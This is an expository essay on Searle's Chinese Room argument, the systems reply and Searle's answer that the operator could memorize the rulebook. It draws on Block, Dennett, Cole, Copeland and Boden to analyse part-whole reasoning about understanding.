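# The systems reply to the Chinese Room, and Searle's answer that the man could memorize the rulebook

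## The Chinese Room and the claim that the whole system understands

The Chinese Room is a thought experiment in the philosophy of mind in which a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers questions in Chinese by following written rules. People outside take his answers for those of a native speaker. The American philosopher John Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, used it to argue that running a computer program is never enough by itself for understanding a language. One of the best-known objections, the systems reply, holds that the man is only part of a larger system, which understands Chinese although he does not. Searle answered that the man could memorize everything, do all the work in his head and still understand no Chinese. The dispute is about who or what is supposed to do the understanding, and whether facts about the man settle the matter.

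### Strong AI and the hamburger stories

Searle distinguished two views of what computers contribute to the study of the mind, which he called weak AI and strong AI. Weak AI, to which he had no objection, holds that a computer is a powerful tool for stating and testing hypotheses about the mind. Strong AI holds that running the right program is enough for a computer to literally understand and have other mental states. Its proponents also claimed that such programs explain how humans understand. The systems reply defends the claim that a computer running the right program understands, and has little to do with the claim about explanation.

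Searle's first target was the work of Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale, who wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one of Searle's examples, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying or tipping. Most readers will say he did not eat the hamburger, although the story never mentions eating. In a companion story, the customer is very pleased with his hamburger and leaves a large tip, and readers will say he ate it. Schank's programs could print the same answers because they stored a representation of the sort of thing people know about restaurants. Searle chose these programs because he knew them well and they made a clear example. He wrote that his argument did not depend on their details, and he meant it to cover any computer simulation of human mental life.

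To disagree with Searle, a defender of the systems reply has to mean that the system literally understands Chinese, in the sense in which Searle understands English. Searle accepted as harmless metaphor the claims that a thermostat perceives changes in temperature or that an adding machine knows how to add. He also granted that understanding comes in degrees. He understood stories in English, understood them less well in French and still less well in German, and did not understand them in Chinese at all. But he argued that a programmed computer, like his car and his adding machine, does not understand even partially.

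### The original room

Searle asks what it would be like if his own mind worked the way the theory describes. He imagines himself alone in a locked room. He knows no Chinese and is not even confident that he could tell Chinese writing from Japanese writing or meaningless squiggles. He receives a large batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with rules in English for correlating it with the first. A third and final batch comes with more English rules. He follows these to match its symbols with those in the first two batches and to hand back certain shapes in response to others.

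Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch of symbols a script, the next one a story and the last one questions. They call the symbols he hands back answers, and the English rules the program. The arrangement copies Schank's. The script corresponds to the stored knowledge about restaurants, the story to the tale of the burned hamburger, and the questions to the question of whether the customer ate it.

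In the original room, the rulebook, the stores of symbols and the scratch paper all lie outside the man who uses them, the operator. Searle says little about the operator's clerical work, but *The mind as the software of the brain*, by the philosopher Ned Block (1995), describes one cycle of it. A slip of paper with squiggles on it comes in under the door. A blackboard on the wall shows the number 17, so the operator takes book 17 from a library and looks up the squiggles. The entry depends on both the squiggles and the marks already on his scratch pad. Following it, he changes the marks on the pad, writes some other squiggles on an output slip, pushes the slip out under another door and changes the number on the board to 193, the book he will need for the next slip. He can do all this without knowing what any of the marks mean, or that they mean anything.

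Block also makes the program more ambitious than Schank's. Block's program describes the symbol processing in the head of an actual Chinese speaker, and the room can converse on any subject that speaker could discuss. Searle similarly stipulates that the programmers become so good at writing rules, and he so good at following them, that nobody who sees only his answers could tell them from a native speaker's.

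Searle adds that the same people also give the man stories and questions in English, which he answers as any native speaker would. Short retellings often drop this detail. To someone outside the room, his English and Chinese answers are equally good. But he knows that the English stories are about restaurants and hamburgers and uses that knowledge to answer, whereas he answers the Chinese questions by matching shapes. The English questions serve as an experimental control, because the man, the kind of task and the quality of the answers stay the same while his understanding differs. If this description is coherent, a person can give good answers without understanding them.

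### Syntax, semantics and implementing

Searle explains the difference using linguists' distinction between syntax, the shape and arrangement of symbols, and semantics, what they mean. A rule such as "when this figure follows that one, write a third" is purely syntactic, and anyone who can tell the figures apart can obey it. Knowing that one of the figures stands for hamburgers is a matter of semantics. Searle calls the symbols in the room "formal", meaning only that the operator can identify them entirely by their shapes. In a 1982 exchange with the philosopher Daniel Dennett in The New York Review of Books, he said that the operator has the symbols and knows what to do with them but has no way to connect any of them with a meaning.

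Searle often states his conclusion in terms of intentionality, the philosophers' word for aboutness, which has no special connection with intending to do something. In Block's example, the thought that the moon is full is about the moon and represents it as full. The operator has many thoughts with intentionality, including thoughts about the rules and the shapes on the paper, but he has none about the hamburgers in the Chinese story.

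Implementing a program means carrying out its steps, whether or not one knows what the program is for. In 1948 the mathematician Alan Turing described a "paper machine", a program written in ordinary language for a person to carry out by hand, and wrote one that played chess. *The Chinese Room Argument*, David Cole's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry (revised October 2024), explains that the person following the instructions need not know how to play chess, or even that the strings of letters and numbers he writes down are chess moves. He still implements a chess program. As in the Chinese Room, but on a smaller scale, the question is whether he plays chess himself or the player is something larger, made up of him, the instructions and the paper.

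### The systems reply and the parts of the system

With these terms in place, Searle's argument against strong AI is short. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy Cole sets it out in three steps:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any computing system that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
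3. Therefore strong AI is false.

The first premise is about whatever system runs the program, while the second is about a man. The conclusion follows if the man is that system. If he is only a part of it, his ignorance is not a direct counterexample, because strong AI does not claim that a part of the system understands. Supporters of strong AI had themselves been careless about what does the understanding. Cole notes that Schank attributes understanding to the computer in the title of a 1978 paper, but to the program, SAM, in the body.

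Before Searle published the Chinese Room argument, he presented it to several researchers in artificial intelligence. His 1980 article includes the most common replies, each labelled with its place of origin. The systems reply comes first, labelled "Berkeley". (Cole's Stanford Encyclopedia entry gives Yale instead, but in Searle's article Yale is the label of a different objection, which puts the computer inside a robot.) Those who give the systems reply agree with Searle that the person in the room understands no Chinese. But in Searle's wording, that person is "merely part of a whole system", and the system does understand the story. The system also includes a ledger containing the rules, pencils and plenty of scratch paper for calculations, and "data banks" of Chinese symbols.

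Each part of the system has a counterpart in an ordinary computer. The table combines Searle's list with the blackboard and the doors from Block's version.

| In the original room | In a computer | Its job |
|---|---|---|
| The operator | The central processing unit (CPU) | Carries out the steps |
| The ledger or library of rules | The program | Fixes which step comes next |
| The data banks of Chinese symbols | Stored data | Hold the symbols that the rules refer to |
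| The scratch paper | Working memory | Holds intermediate results |
| The number on the blackboard | The current state of the CPU | Helps to select the next rule |
| The slips under the doors | Input and output | Carry questions in and answers out |

Much of the reply's appeal comes from comparing the operator to a computer's CPU. As Block points out, the CPU is one chip among many on the main circuit board. People who hope for thinking computers do not expect that chip to think on its own, but to be part of something that thinks. If the operator does the CPU's job, they would have predicted that he would not understand Chinese.

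The comparison is weak in one respect, though, because the operator is a conscious agent and a CPU is not, as Margaret Boden, a philosopher of cognitive science, observed in 1988. Readers of the thought experiment naturally take the operator's point of view, because it is the only one given, and from there they see rules and squiggles. Boden counted this against Searle, since a view from inside one component is likely to miss what is true of the whole system. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* similarly argues that the example encourages readers to look for understanding in the wrong agent. Even so, there may be no agent in the example that understands Chinese.

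The term "the system" can also mislead. It refers to everything that helps produce the Chinese answers, namely the operator, the rules, the symbol stores and the working memory. It does not include the walls of the room, which play no part in producing them. Searle reported in The New York Review of Books that an early inventor of the reply had told him that the room understands Chinese, but the reply does not have to be defended in that form.

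Searle and Dennett also disagreed about how to picture the system's size. Searle had ridiculed the idea that a man who does not understand Chinese might do so in conjunction with "bits of paper". Dennett complained that this phrase made the system sound hardly different from a man alone. A program that could pass any Turing test, in which a judge converses in writing and tries to tell the machine from a human being, would be enormous. Dennett suggested that a fairer picture would be a person together with the Library of Congress and its staff. Searle replied that he had always assumed a very large number of bits of paper and that his objection held at any size. Dennett's correction is fair, since a few sheets of paper are a poor picture of the system, but it does not show that the larger system understands anything.

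### The negative claim and the positive claim

Block separates two claims in the systems reply. The negative claim is that the man's failure to understand Chinese does not show that the system fails to understand it. Block illustrates this with a company. If Bill has never sold uranium to North Korea, it does not follow that his company never has, because someone else there may have made the sale. The stronger, positive claim is that the whole system, made up of the man, the program, the blackboard, the paper and the doors, does understand Chinese.

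The negative claim can be true even if the positive one is false. Suppose that Bill's company has never sold uranium to anyone. It would still be a mistake to infer this from Bill's record alone, because an investigator would also have to check what everyone else in the firm had sold. Likewise, Searle may be right that the system in the original room understands nothing, even if the operator's ignorance doesn't prove it. The positive claim, however, does imply the negative one. If the system understands Chinese and the operator does not, then the room is itself a case in which the whole has an understanding that the part lacks, so the inference from part to whole fails.

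The two claims affect Searle's argument differently. If only the negative claim holds, the argument has a gap and does not refute strong AI, but nobody has yet given a reason to believe strong AI is true. If the positive claim also holds, something in the original room does understand Chinese, and Searle has described the room wrongly. Pointing out the gap is not enough to establish the positive claim, and whether there is any reason to think the system understands is a separate question.

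Block was among the first to press the systems reply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also lists the philosophers Jack Copeland, Daniel Dennett, John Haugeland and Georges Rey among its defenders, along with the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. They emphasize different claims. Copeland mainly makes a negative claim, that nothing about the whole follows from the ignorance of the individuals who do the work. Dennett, writing for Hofstadter as well as himself, made the positive claim that the whole "supersystem" has powers that its parts lack. Block is more guarded about the positive claim. He thinks that people will accept it to the extent that they already find it plausible, as an empirical theory, that minds work by manipulating symbols. Searle objected that the systems reply begs the question, because its defenders insist without argument that the system must understand Chinese.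 Defenders of the positive claim need to answer this objection, but it does not affect the negative claim, which does not imply that the system understands anything.

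## Whether the man's ignorance shows anything about the system

Searle and the defenders of the systems reply agree that the operator in the original room understands no Chinese. They disagree about whether anything follows for the system. A tempting way to get from one to the other is the part-to-whole inference, which is reasoning that a whole lacks a property because one of its parts lacks it:

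1. The operator is a part of the system.
2. The operator does not understand Chinese.
3. Therefore the system does not understand Chinese.

Both premises can be true while the conclusion is false, because neither connects what the man understands with what the system understands. The argument needs a further premise, for example that a system understands Chinese only if every part of it does. That premise is hard to believe, because a native speaker of Chinese has parts, such as her feet, that don't understand Chinese.

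### The missing premise

In Block's uranium example, the same gap separates Bill's sales record from his company's. Adding the premise that Bill makes all the company's sales would close the gap, but only because of how this company divides its work. The matching premise for the room is that the system understands only what the operator understands. Defenders of the systems reply deny this, so Searle would need a separate reason for it.

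For some other properties the inference works. If the company pays Bill $80,000 a year, his pay is not below $50,000, and neither is the company's total wage bill, because it includes his pay and nobody's pay is negative. The inference fails for uranium sales because one salesman's record doesn't limit what the others sell. Whether a part's lack of a property carries over to the whole therefore depends on the property, and the form of the argument doesn't show which kind of property understanding is.

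The uranium example differs from the room, though. If Bill's company did sell uranium, someone else there made the sale. In the room, the other parts of the system are a ledger, stores of symbols and paper, and nobody thinks any of these understands Chinese by itself. Someone on Searle's side can therefore offer a better argument, that the system does not understand Chinese because none of its parts does. This argument assumes that a system understands Chinese only if at least one of its parts does. That premise is more plausible than requiring every part to understand, and the uranium example does not refute it, because if nobody at the company has sold uranium, presumably the company hasn't either.

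To resist the improved argument, a defender of the systems reply needs cases in which a whole has a property that none of its parts has, and such cases are common. No single employee of an aircraft manufacturer has ever built an airliner, but the company may have built hundreds. Water is liquid, although no single water molecule is. Searle himself used liquidity to explain how a brain can have mental states, in his 1982 exchange with Dennett in The New York Review of Books. He wrote that mental states are real features of the brain, but at a higher level of description than individual neurons. So he accepts that a whole can have mental properties that its smallest parts lack.

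### Neurons and mathematics students

The brain is the hardest case for anyone who argues that the system cannot understand because none of its components does. Presumably no neuron in a Chinese speaker's head understands Chinese. If a whole could understand only when some component did, her brain would not understand Chinese either. Dennett warned that an argument that starts with a little bit of brain activity and moves on to a bigger bit is heading for the conclusion that the activity of the whole brain is not enough. SWM (2010), in *Re: Searle's CRA and its Implications*, quoted this warning on a philosophy mailing list, along with another member's objection that it applies only if a brain is itself a system of hardware and software. The objector has a point, since Searle thinks that brains have something programs lack. But in that case the argument depends on this difference between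 brains and programs, and not on the premise about parts and wholes, which would apply to both if it were true.

The German philosopher Gottfried Leibniz accepted a conclusion of this kind. He imagined a machine that could think and perceive, enlarged until a visitor could walk inside, as into a mill. The visitor would find only parts working on one another, and nothing to explain a perception. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Leibniz concluded that perception must belong to simple substances, not to compounds or machines. His position is consistent, but Searle cannot adopt it, because Searle holds that brains, which are compounds, produce understanding.

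In 1984, Cole described a case that challenges the idea that the operator's ignorance is better evidence about the system than a neuron's because the operator, unlike a neuron, is a person and could have understood Chinese. Cole imagined that each of his neurons was conscious and fully aware of what it was doing, including squirting neurotransmitters at its neighbours. He argued that such neurons would find it implausible that their joint activity produced an understanding of English that none of them had. But Cole does understand English. If his case is coherent, a system can understand a language even though all its working parts are conscious and none of them understands it.

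In the Soviet short story "The Game" (1961), by Anatoly Mickevich, writing as A. Dneprov, 1,400 mathematics students work as a digital computer in a stadium. For four hours, each student does small calculations on binary numbers from one neighbour and passes the results to another. The next day they learn that together they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. In one sense the stadium translated the sentence, although no student did. Mickevich's protagonist takes the game as proof that even a perfect simulation of machine thinking is not thinking. He may be right, but the students' ignorance of what they were doing does not prove it, because they would have been just as ignorant if the stadium as a whole had understood the sentence.

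Copeland made a similar criticism in 2002, discussing a version of Searle's argument with many people in place of one operator. The individual players understand no Chinese, but nothing follows about the simulation as a whole, and Copeland thought the fallacy "even more glaring" than in the original room. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose drew the opposite lesson from the same sort of case. He imagined a room the size of India, with Indians doing the processing, and found it very implausible that an understanding would accompany their work without affecting anyone's consciousness. But Cole's neurons would mistakenly react in the same way to the suggestion that he understands English.

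### The argument from levels

Dennett and Boden gave a reason to expect the inference from the man to the system to fail for understanding in particular. In *The milk of human intentionality*, a commentary printed with Searle's article, Dennett (1980) claimed that he understands English and his brain does not. On this view, understanding belongs to the whole person. The brain plays a large part in it but is at the wrong level to be what understands.

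Dennett later described this as a point about a "category mistake", the error of attributing to one kind of thing a property that belongs to another kind. The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle gave the example of a visitor who has seen the colleges, libraries and laboratories and then asks where the university is. The visitor is looking for another building, but the university is the way those buildings and their members are organized. On Dennett's view, someone makes a similar mistake if they find no understanding in the parts of a system and conclude that the system has none.

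Boden made the charge in 1988. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she wrote that computational psychology does not credit the brain with "seeing bean-sprouts or understanding English", because only people do such things. In her view, the brain is the causal basis of intelligence but not its bearer. *boden bullet points*, a set of course notes on her paper, adds that she recognized cells in the brain that do mechanical but somewhat intelligent tasks, such as detecting visual edges, while denying that the brain has "full-blooded intentionality". She could therefore accept that parts of a person process information without accepting that any of them understands a sentence.

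Boden was responding directly to a variant of the Chinese Room in which Searle sits inside a robot. Without his knowing it, some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from the robot's television camera, and some of those he hands back drive the motors in its arms and legs. Searle is doing the job of the robot's brain. Boden objected to describing this "pseudo-brain" as understanding English, as Searle does when he says that he understands the rules. She argued that if a real brain is not the sort of thing that understands English, neither is the robot's pseudo-brain.

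An obvious difficulty for Boden's charge is that the operator is a person, and it is no mistake to say that he understands English. The charge makes better sense as a claim about his job, which is to compare shapes and follow rules. A chip could do this equally well, and his English matters only because the rules happen to be in English. He speaks truthfully as a person when he says he understands no Chinese, but in the system he does only the work of a CPU.

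The argument from levels also creates a problem for people who think the system understands Chinese. If a brain is the wrong kind of thing to understand a language, then the combination of a man, a ledger and a heap of paper may be too. The argument only removes a reason for denying that the system understands, so they would still have to show that the system is enough like a person to be credited with understanding.

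### Digesting, eating and enjoying pizza

Dennett claimed that Searle's brain does not understand English. Searle found this as implausible as insisting that he digests pizza but his stomach and digestive tract do not. A person digests food because an organ in his body digests it, and Searle thought that a person likewise understands English because his brain does.

Dennett answered in The New York Review of Books that the comparison depends on the verb "digest" and fails with "eat" or "enjoy". It sounds wrong to say that Searle's stomach eats pizza, and doubtful that his mouth does. No part of him enjoys it either, and Dennett thought it pointless to look for a "pizza-enjoying subsystem" in a human being. He thought people made the same error in the other direction when they denied that a supersystem understands Chinese because none of its subsystems does.

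The verbs differ because they describe different kinds of things. Digestion is a chemical process in a particular place, and a stomach could in principle continue it for a while outside the body. Eating is something an animal does with its mouth and throat. Enjoyment is a state of mind, and people attribute it to whoever is in that state.

In everyday use, "understand" is closest to "enjoy". People say that a woman understands Chinese if she gets the jokes, follows the directions and answers the questions, and they don't ask whether her brain understands it too. But this usage doesn't settle Searle's point, which is about which part of her body is responsible for the understanding. If surgeons could keep a brain alive outside its body and thoughts in English continued in it, many people would say that something still understood English, and the brain would be the only candidate. In that respect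 understanding resembles digestion. Searle's verbs may therefore be a better guide than Dennett's to which organ is responsible for understanding, even though Dennett's are a better guide to what people credit with it.

Whether understanding is more like enjoyment or digestion matters less for the room than the dispute suggests. If it is like enjoyment, a system can understand Chinese although no part of it does, and the man's ignorance shows nothing about the system. If it is like digestion, a person understands because one organ does. This seems to favour Searle, but the man's ignorance would count against the system only if he corresponded to the whole stomach. In the original room he is more like a single stomach cell, which does not digest a pizza by itself, because the rules, the symbols and most of the intermediate results are outside him.

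### "Bits of paper" and the misquotation

Searle ridiculed the idea that a man and "bits of paper" might together understand Chinese. He wrote that he could not easily imagine how anyone not "in the grip of an ideology" would find it plausible, and that he felt somewhat embarrassed to answer the theory at all.

Hofstadter and Dennett reprinted Searle's article in their anthology *The Mind's I*, followed by their own "Reflection". Searle reviewed the book in The New York Review of Books in April 1982 and accused them of fabricating a quotation. They had claimed that he casually described part of the system as "a few slips of paper", and that this comment showed how his own image had blinded him. The phrase does not appear in his article. He complained that they repeated it five times and based their argument on it, although it ran "dead opposite" to what he had said. In a footnote he added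 that the initials at the end of the Reflection identified Hofstadter as the culprit.

Dennett replied in June. He admitted the misquotation, apologized and said that he and Hofstadter had arranged a correction for any future printings. But he denied that it was deliberate or that it mattered. He wrote that once they had restored "bits of paper", they would not need to change another word or comma. He thought the real phrase, like the false one, hid the difference in level between a man and a huge system that contains him. He made the comparison with the Library of Congress to show that difference.

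Searle was right that he had never described a small program. This mattered to him because Hofstadter and Dennett's version of the reply relied on the program's size and complexity. But Dennett was right about the tone. Searle's passage was meant to make the systems reply look silly, and "bits of paper" does that better than "a large ledger" would have. The program's size matters somewhat to the inference from the man's ignorance to the system's, because the more the system contains besides him, the weaker his ignorance is as evidence about the whole.

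Dennett's letter also quoted a private letter in which Searle gave a further argument. Searle wrote that the man together with the bits of paper "is no different from man alone", however big the program, because paper adds nothing to the neurophysiological powers of his brain. Dennett called this a plain misunderstanding. He replied that nobody claims the paper gives the man new powers, only that the whole supersystem has powers of its own.

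Searle's remark is better than Dennett allowed, because it points to a premise that would make the inference valid. Suppose that understanding Chinese requires certain neurophysiological powers, that the operator's brain lacks them, and that ledgers and paper do not supply them. Then the system lacks them too and does not understand Chinese. But supporters of strong AI reject the first supposition. They think the right program is enough, whatever it runs on, so Searle cannot use the supposition against them without independent support. In his published reply, Searle said he had meant the passage only to point out that the system in the example does not duplicate the capacities of a Chinese speaker's brain, not to answer the systems reply.

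### Whether Searle argued from the part to the whole

Dennett took Searle to be arguing that the system does not understand because none of its subsystems does. Searle replied in The New York Review of Books that this "is not and has never been my argument", and that he had not made it in his published writings or in his letter. He called the distinction between the system and its subsystems quite valid but irrelevant, because in his view neither the man nor the system can attach meaning to the symbols.

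The 1980 article mostly supports Searle. In his official answer to the systems reply, he argues that once the man has memorized the rules and symbols, the system "is just a part of him", so it cannot understand if he does not. Here Searle is reasoning from the whole (the man) to a part (the system), which is the reverse of the inference Dennett criticized.

Before he considers any replies, Searle moves directly from his own failure to understand to the computer's. In the Chinese case, he writes, "the computer is me", and in other cases the computer has nothing more than he has. He takes himself to be the whole computer, so he is not reasoning from a part to a whole. A defender of the systems reply will object that he is only the processor, and that the ledger and the paper are also parts of the computer. Searle could answer that these extra parts make no difference to understanding. With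 that premise his argument is valid and no longer depends on a general principle about parts and wholes. But the two sides disagree about that premise, and Searle has given no argument for it by this point in the article.

Searle presents his remark about bits of paper as a reason to find the systems reply implausible and does not claim to deduce anything from it. But a reader who finds it persuasive is probably assuming that adding paper to someone who does not understand Chinese cannot produce something that does. This assumption is close to the part-to-whole inference, and Dennett had good reason to object to it even though Searle never set it out as an argument.

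Searle comes closest to stating the inference in a later variant, in which the man operates valves in a set of water pipes. Each connection in the pipes corresponds to a synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain, and when he has turned all the right valves, the answers come out in Chinese. Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, and he calls it absurd to suppose that the two together do. Taken alone, this is an argument from the ignorance of every part to the ignorance of the whole, and it has the gap that Dennett complained of. But in the same sentence Searle adds that the man could internalize the structure of the pipes and do all the "neuron firings" in his imagination.

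## Searle's answer: the man memorizes everything

Searle answers the systems reply by supposing that the man memorizes the rules in the ledger and the data banks of Chinese symbols, and does every calculation in his head. He no longer needs the room and can work outdoors. He still answers Chinese questions as well as a native speaker, but according to Searle he still understands none of them. Defenders of the systems reply can no longer point to the rest of the room, so if they think something understands Chinese, they have to find it inside the man.

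In Block's account, the man memorizes the whole library of rule books. He remembers what he would have written on the scratch pads and which number the blackboard would have shown. He listens to people speaking Chinese and speaks it back to them, instead of taking slips from under a door. This case is more general than the room because it can cover everything a Chinese speaker does, not only an exchange of notes. The people he meets may think they are having a learned conversation with him, but he is aware only of using the program to work out which noises to make next.

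No human being could memorize the whole rulebook, as Hofstadter and Dennett pointed out. In his April 1982 review in The New York Review of Books, Searle agreed but called the point irrelevant, and gave the man "a super memory and a super intelligence". He could fairly do this if he meant the case as a counterexample, because strong AI is a claim about anything that runs the right program, and even an imaginary exception would refute it if it were coherent. But the more extraordinary the man's mind is, the less certain we can be about what he would understand.

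### The argument in five steps

Searle gives his argument in a few sentences and leaves some of it unstated. Written out in full, it has five steps:

1. In the memorized case, everything in the system is in the man.
2. The man does not understand Chinese.
3. If the man does not understand Chinese, nothing that is merely a part of him understands it.
4. Therefore the system in the memorized case does not understand Chinese.
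5. Memorizing the rules and symbols removed no understanding, so the system in the original room did not understand Chinese either.

Step 1 is how Searle sets up the case. Step 2 carries over from the original room, where defenders of the systems reply accept it, but some critics doubt that it would still be true of a man who had learned so much. In step 3, Searle infers that a part lacks a property because the whole lacks it. Block's uranium example concerns the reverse inference, from part to whole, so it doesn't count against step 3. If anything, it helps Searle, because if a company has never sold uranium, Bill has never sold any on its behalf.

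Copeland reconstructs the argument in nearly the same way in *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym*. He finds two premises in Searle's answer to the systems reply that would repair the original argument. The first is that the system is part of the man. The second, which Copeland calls the Part-Of principle, is that if a person cannot do something, no part of that person can do it. He accepts that the two premises make the argument valid, but he rejects the principle as false and complains that Searle never defends it.

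Copeland's version needs a counterpart to step 5 but has none. The system is part of the man only after he has memorized everything. In the original room, the ledger is in front of him and he is part of the system. An argument that assumes the system is part of the man therefore supports no conclusion about the original room, which is the one the systems reply was meant to explain.

### The man as the system, or the system as part of the man

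Searle is not consistent about how the man who has memorized everything is related to the system. He writes that the man "incorporates the entire system" and that there is nothing to it "that he does not encompass". This could mean that the man and the system are now identical, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it that way: "The man would now be the entire system". But Searle soon afterwards calls the system "just a part of him". He also writes that the man understands nothing of the Chinese and that "a fortiori", or all the more so, neither does the system. That phrase makes sense if the system is only part of the man, but not if it is the man himself.

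The two relations support different inferences. If the man and the system are identical, whatever is true of one is true of the other. Mary Ann Evans was the author of *Middlemarch*, so if Evans was born in Warwickshire, the author of *Middlemarch* was born there too. Likewise, if the man is the system and he does not understand Chinese, the system does not understand it either, and Searle does not need step 3.

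If the system is only a part of the man, Searle needs step 3 to conclude anything about it. Parts often have properties that the whole lacks. For example, a grown man's hand weighs less than a kilogram, though the man does not. Searle would have to explain why understanding Chinese is not such a property, and he gives no general reason in the 1980 article.

Searle's answer would therefore work much better if the man and the system were identical, and there is an argument that they are. The system includes the operator, the rules, the symbol stores and the working memory. If the operator is the whole man, the system contains the man. Once he has memorized everything, the man also contains the rest of the system. Each then contains the other completely, and two things that do so seem to be the same thing.

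A defender of the systems reply can answer that the operator's job uses only part of the man. He uses his English to follow the rules, but his childhood memories and his taste in music contribute nothing to the Chinese answers, so they don't belong to the system. On this account the system is only a part of him, which is consistent with step 1's requirement that everything in the system be in the man.

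The man's history also counts against identifying him with the system. He existed for years before he learned the rules, but the system in his head did not. If he later forgot the rules, he would still exist and the system would not. If the man and the system were one thing, they could not have different histories.

This test is less decisive than it looks, because "the system" might describe a role that the man takes on when he runs the program. A woman exists before she becomes prime minister and usually after she leaves office, but while in office she is the prime minister. Cole's statement of the argument against strong AI in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows for this, because he counts as a computing system any system, "human or otherwise", that can run a program. That includes the man who has memorized the rulebook. If strong AI is the claim that whatever runs the program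 comes to understand Chinese, it implies that the man will. If he doesn't, strong AI is false, and Searle doesn't need a principle about parts.

Haugeland argued in 2002, as the encyclopedia also reports, that the man's failure to understand is irrelevant because he is just the implementer, and any understanding would belong to the system he implements. On this view, "running the program" can mean either carrying out the steps, which the man does, or being the system whose workings the program describes. Defenders of strong AI would then have to say that understanding belongs to the system that the steps bring about, not to whoever carries them out. This seems natural in the original room, where the man is obviously one component among several. The same distinction applies once he has memorized everything, though it is harder to accept when the only thing in view is a man standing in a field.

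Cole and Block deny that the man becomes the system. According to the encyclopedia, they think the result would be much more like a case of multiple personality, with one person in the man's head who speaks only English and another who speaks only Chinese. The Chinese speaker would be a sub-part of Searle, not Searle himself. Cole and Block can therefore accept Searle's phrase "just a part of him" and reject only the conclusion he draws from it. If they are right about how the man and the system are related, Searle's argument depends on step 3.

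### The ledger and scratch paper in the head

Searle's answer is appealing in large part because the reader now pictures only a man. Block describes the memorized case as an attempt to destroy the analogy between looking inside a computer and looking inside the room. He replies that the system's other components are "not gone" but are harder to see, because they now exist as mental counterparts of the books, the pads and the blackboard.

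For instance, the operator might find a rule in book 17, built from Block's examples, that applies when the input is squiggle-squiggle and there is a circle on sheet A. The operator would then copy the circle onto sheet B, answer squoggle-squoggle and go to book 193.

| Step | On paper | In the head |
|---|---|---|
| Check the current state | He reads 17 on the blackboard | He remembers that the number is 17 |
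| Find the rule | He takes down book 17 and looks up squiggle-squiggle | He recalls what book 17 says about squiggle-squiggle |
| Check the working memory | He sees a circle on sheet A | He remembers that sheet A would have a circle on it |
| Change the working memory | He copies the circle onto sheet B | He memorizes a circle for sheet B as well |
| Give the answer | He writes squoggle-squoggle and pushes the slip under the door | He writes squoggle-squoggle and hands it over |
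| Set the next state | He wipes off 17 and writes 193 | He remembers 193 in place of 17 |

The steps are the same in both columns, and everything the man uses on paper has a counterpart in his memory. These counterparts can fail separately. If he remembers 139 instead of 193, his next answer will probably be wrong even though he knows every rule, just as it would be if he misread the blackboard. If he remembers the right number but forgets one page of book 193, he will go wrong only when he needs that page. His memory of the rules and his memory of the current state therefore have different functions, although both are in the same head.

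In Block's description, the man now does the CPU's work, as before, while also simulating the components that used to lie around him. Block concludes that if the positive claim of the systems reply is correct, the system that the man implements in his head understands Chinese too. This conclusion is conditional, and nothing in the table suggests that either system understands anything. But it makes step 1 less damaging to the systems reply than it first appears, because step 1 is about where the components are, and the systems reply never required them to be outside the man.

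John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, favoured the systems reply but liked the memorized case. In his *Letter to Scientific American about Searle article* (1990), he wrote that a man who had memorized the rules would be doing what computers do all the time when they run an interpreter, a program that carries out the instructions of another program. A laptop may run a chess program in this way, with both programs using the same chips. Only the chess program contains chess strategy, and programmers routinely tell the two programs apart by what they do. The comparison supports Block's point that two systems can share the same hardware, but it does not settle whether the inner one understands anything.

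### From the memorized case back to the original room

Even if Searle has shown that the system in the man's head understands nothing, a defender of the systems reply could still say that the original system understood Chinese and that its understanding disappeared when the man memorized the rules. Step 5 rules this out. Searle doesn't argue for it separately, but supporters of strong AI can hardly reject it. They hold that understanding depends on the program and not on what the program runs on, and moving the rules from paper to memory doesn't change the program. Searle has a different reason to accept the step. He thinks that paper adds nothing to the powers of the man's brain, so the man loses nothing relevant by giving it up.

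The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this part of the argument with later work on the "extended mind", the idea that things outside a person's body can be part of his mind. Andy Clark and David Chalmers (1998) described Otto, a man with memory loss who uses a notebook as his memory. The encyclopedia suggests that if Otto can regain an ability by moving information out of his head, Searle can arguably do the reverse. By memorizing the room's rules and notebooks, he should acquire any abilities that the extended system had. But he still doesn't know what the Chinese word for hamburger means, and Searle in effect concludes that there was never any understanding in the original room.

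The comparison with Otto makes a stronger claim than step 5. Step 5 says that any understanding in the original system would survive the move into the man's head. The comparison adds that the man himself would then have that understanding. If that were true, Searle would not need step 3. He could argue that if the original system had understood Chinese, the man would understand it after memorizing the rules, and that since he does not, the original system did not either.

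But Otto's notebook differs from the operator's ledger because Otto can read the information in it and use it to do something he wants to do. Suppose he wants to visit a museum, looks up the address and goes there. If he and the notebook together can be said to remember the address, the person who remembers it is Otto, and it would still be Otto if he then learned the address by heart. The operator, by contrast, learns from the ledger which shape to write next, but never learns from it that the customer left without eating his hamburger.

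If the original system understood the story, the understanding did not belong to the man operating it, and memorizing the ledger gives no obvious reason for it to become his. Otto's case supports the claim that an ability can survive a move between a notebook and a head. It supports the stronger claim, that the man himself would understand the story, only if the original system was simply the man with a larger memory, which defenders of the systems reply deny.

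### From a proof to an illustration

In the 1980 article, memorizing is Searle's main answer to the systems reply, and he argues from the man's failure to understand to the system's. He changed the order in his April 1982 review in The New York Review of Books. There he begins with what he calls the obvious objection, that the system has no more way of attaching meaning to the symbols than the man had. Like the man, it "has a syntax but no semantics". He then introduces the memorized case, writing that "you can see this by simply imagining" that the man internalizes the system.

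Searle quoted the same passage in his June reply to Dennett in The New York Review of Books. Searle (1990), in *Is the brain's mind a computer program?*, presents the argument in the same order. He writes that shuffling symbols gives no access to their meanings, that this is as true of the whole room as of the person inside it, and that we can see this by imagining that the person memorizes everything.

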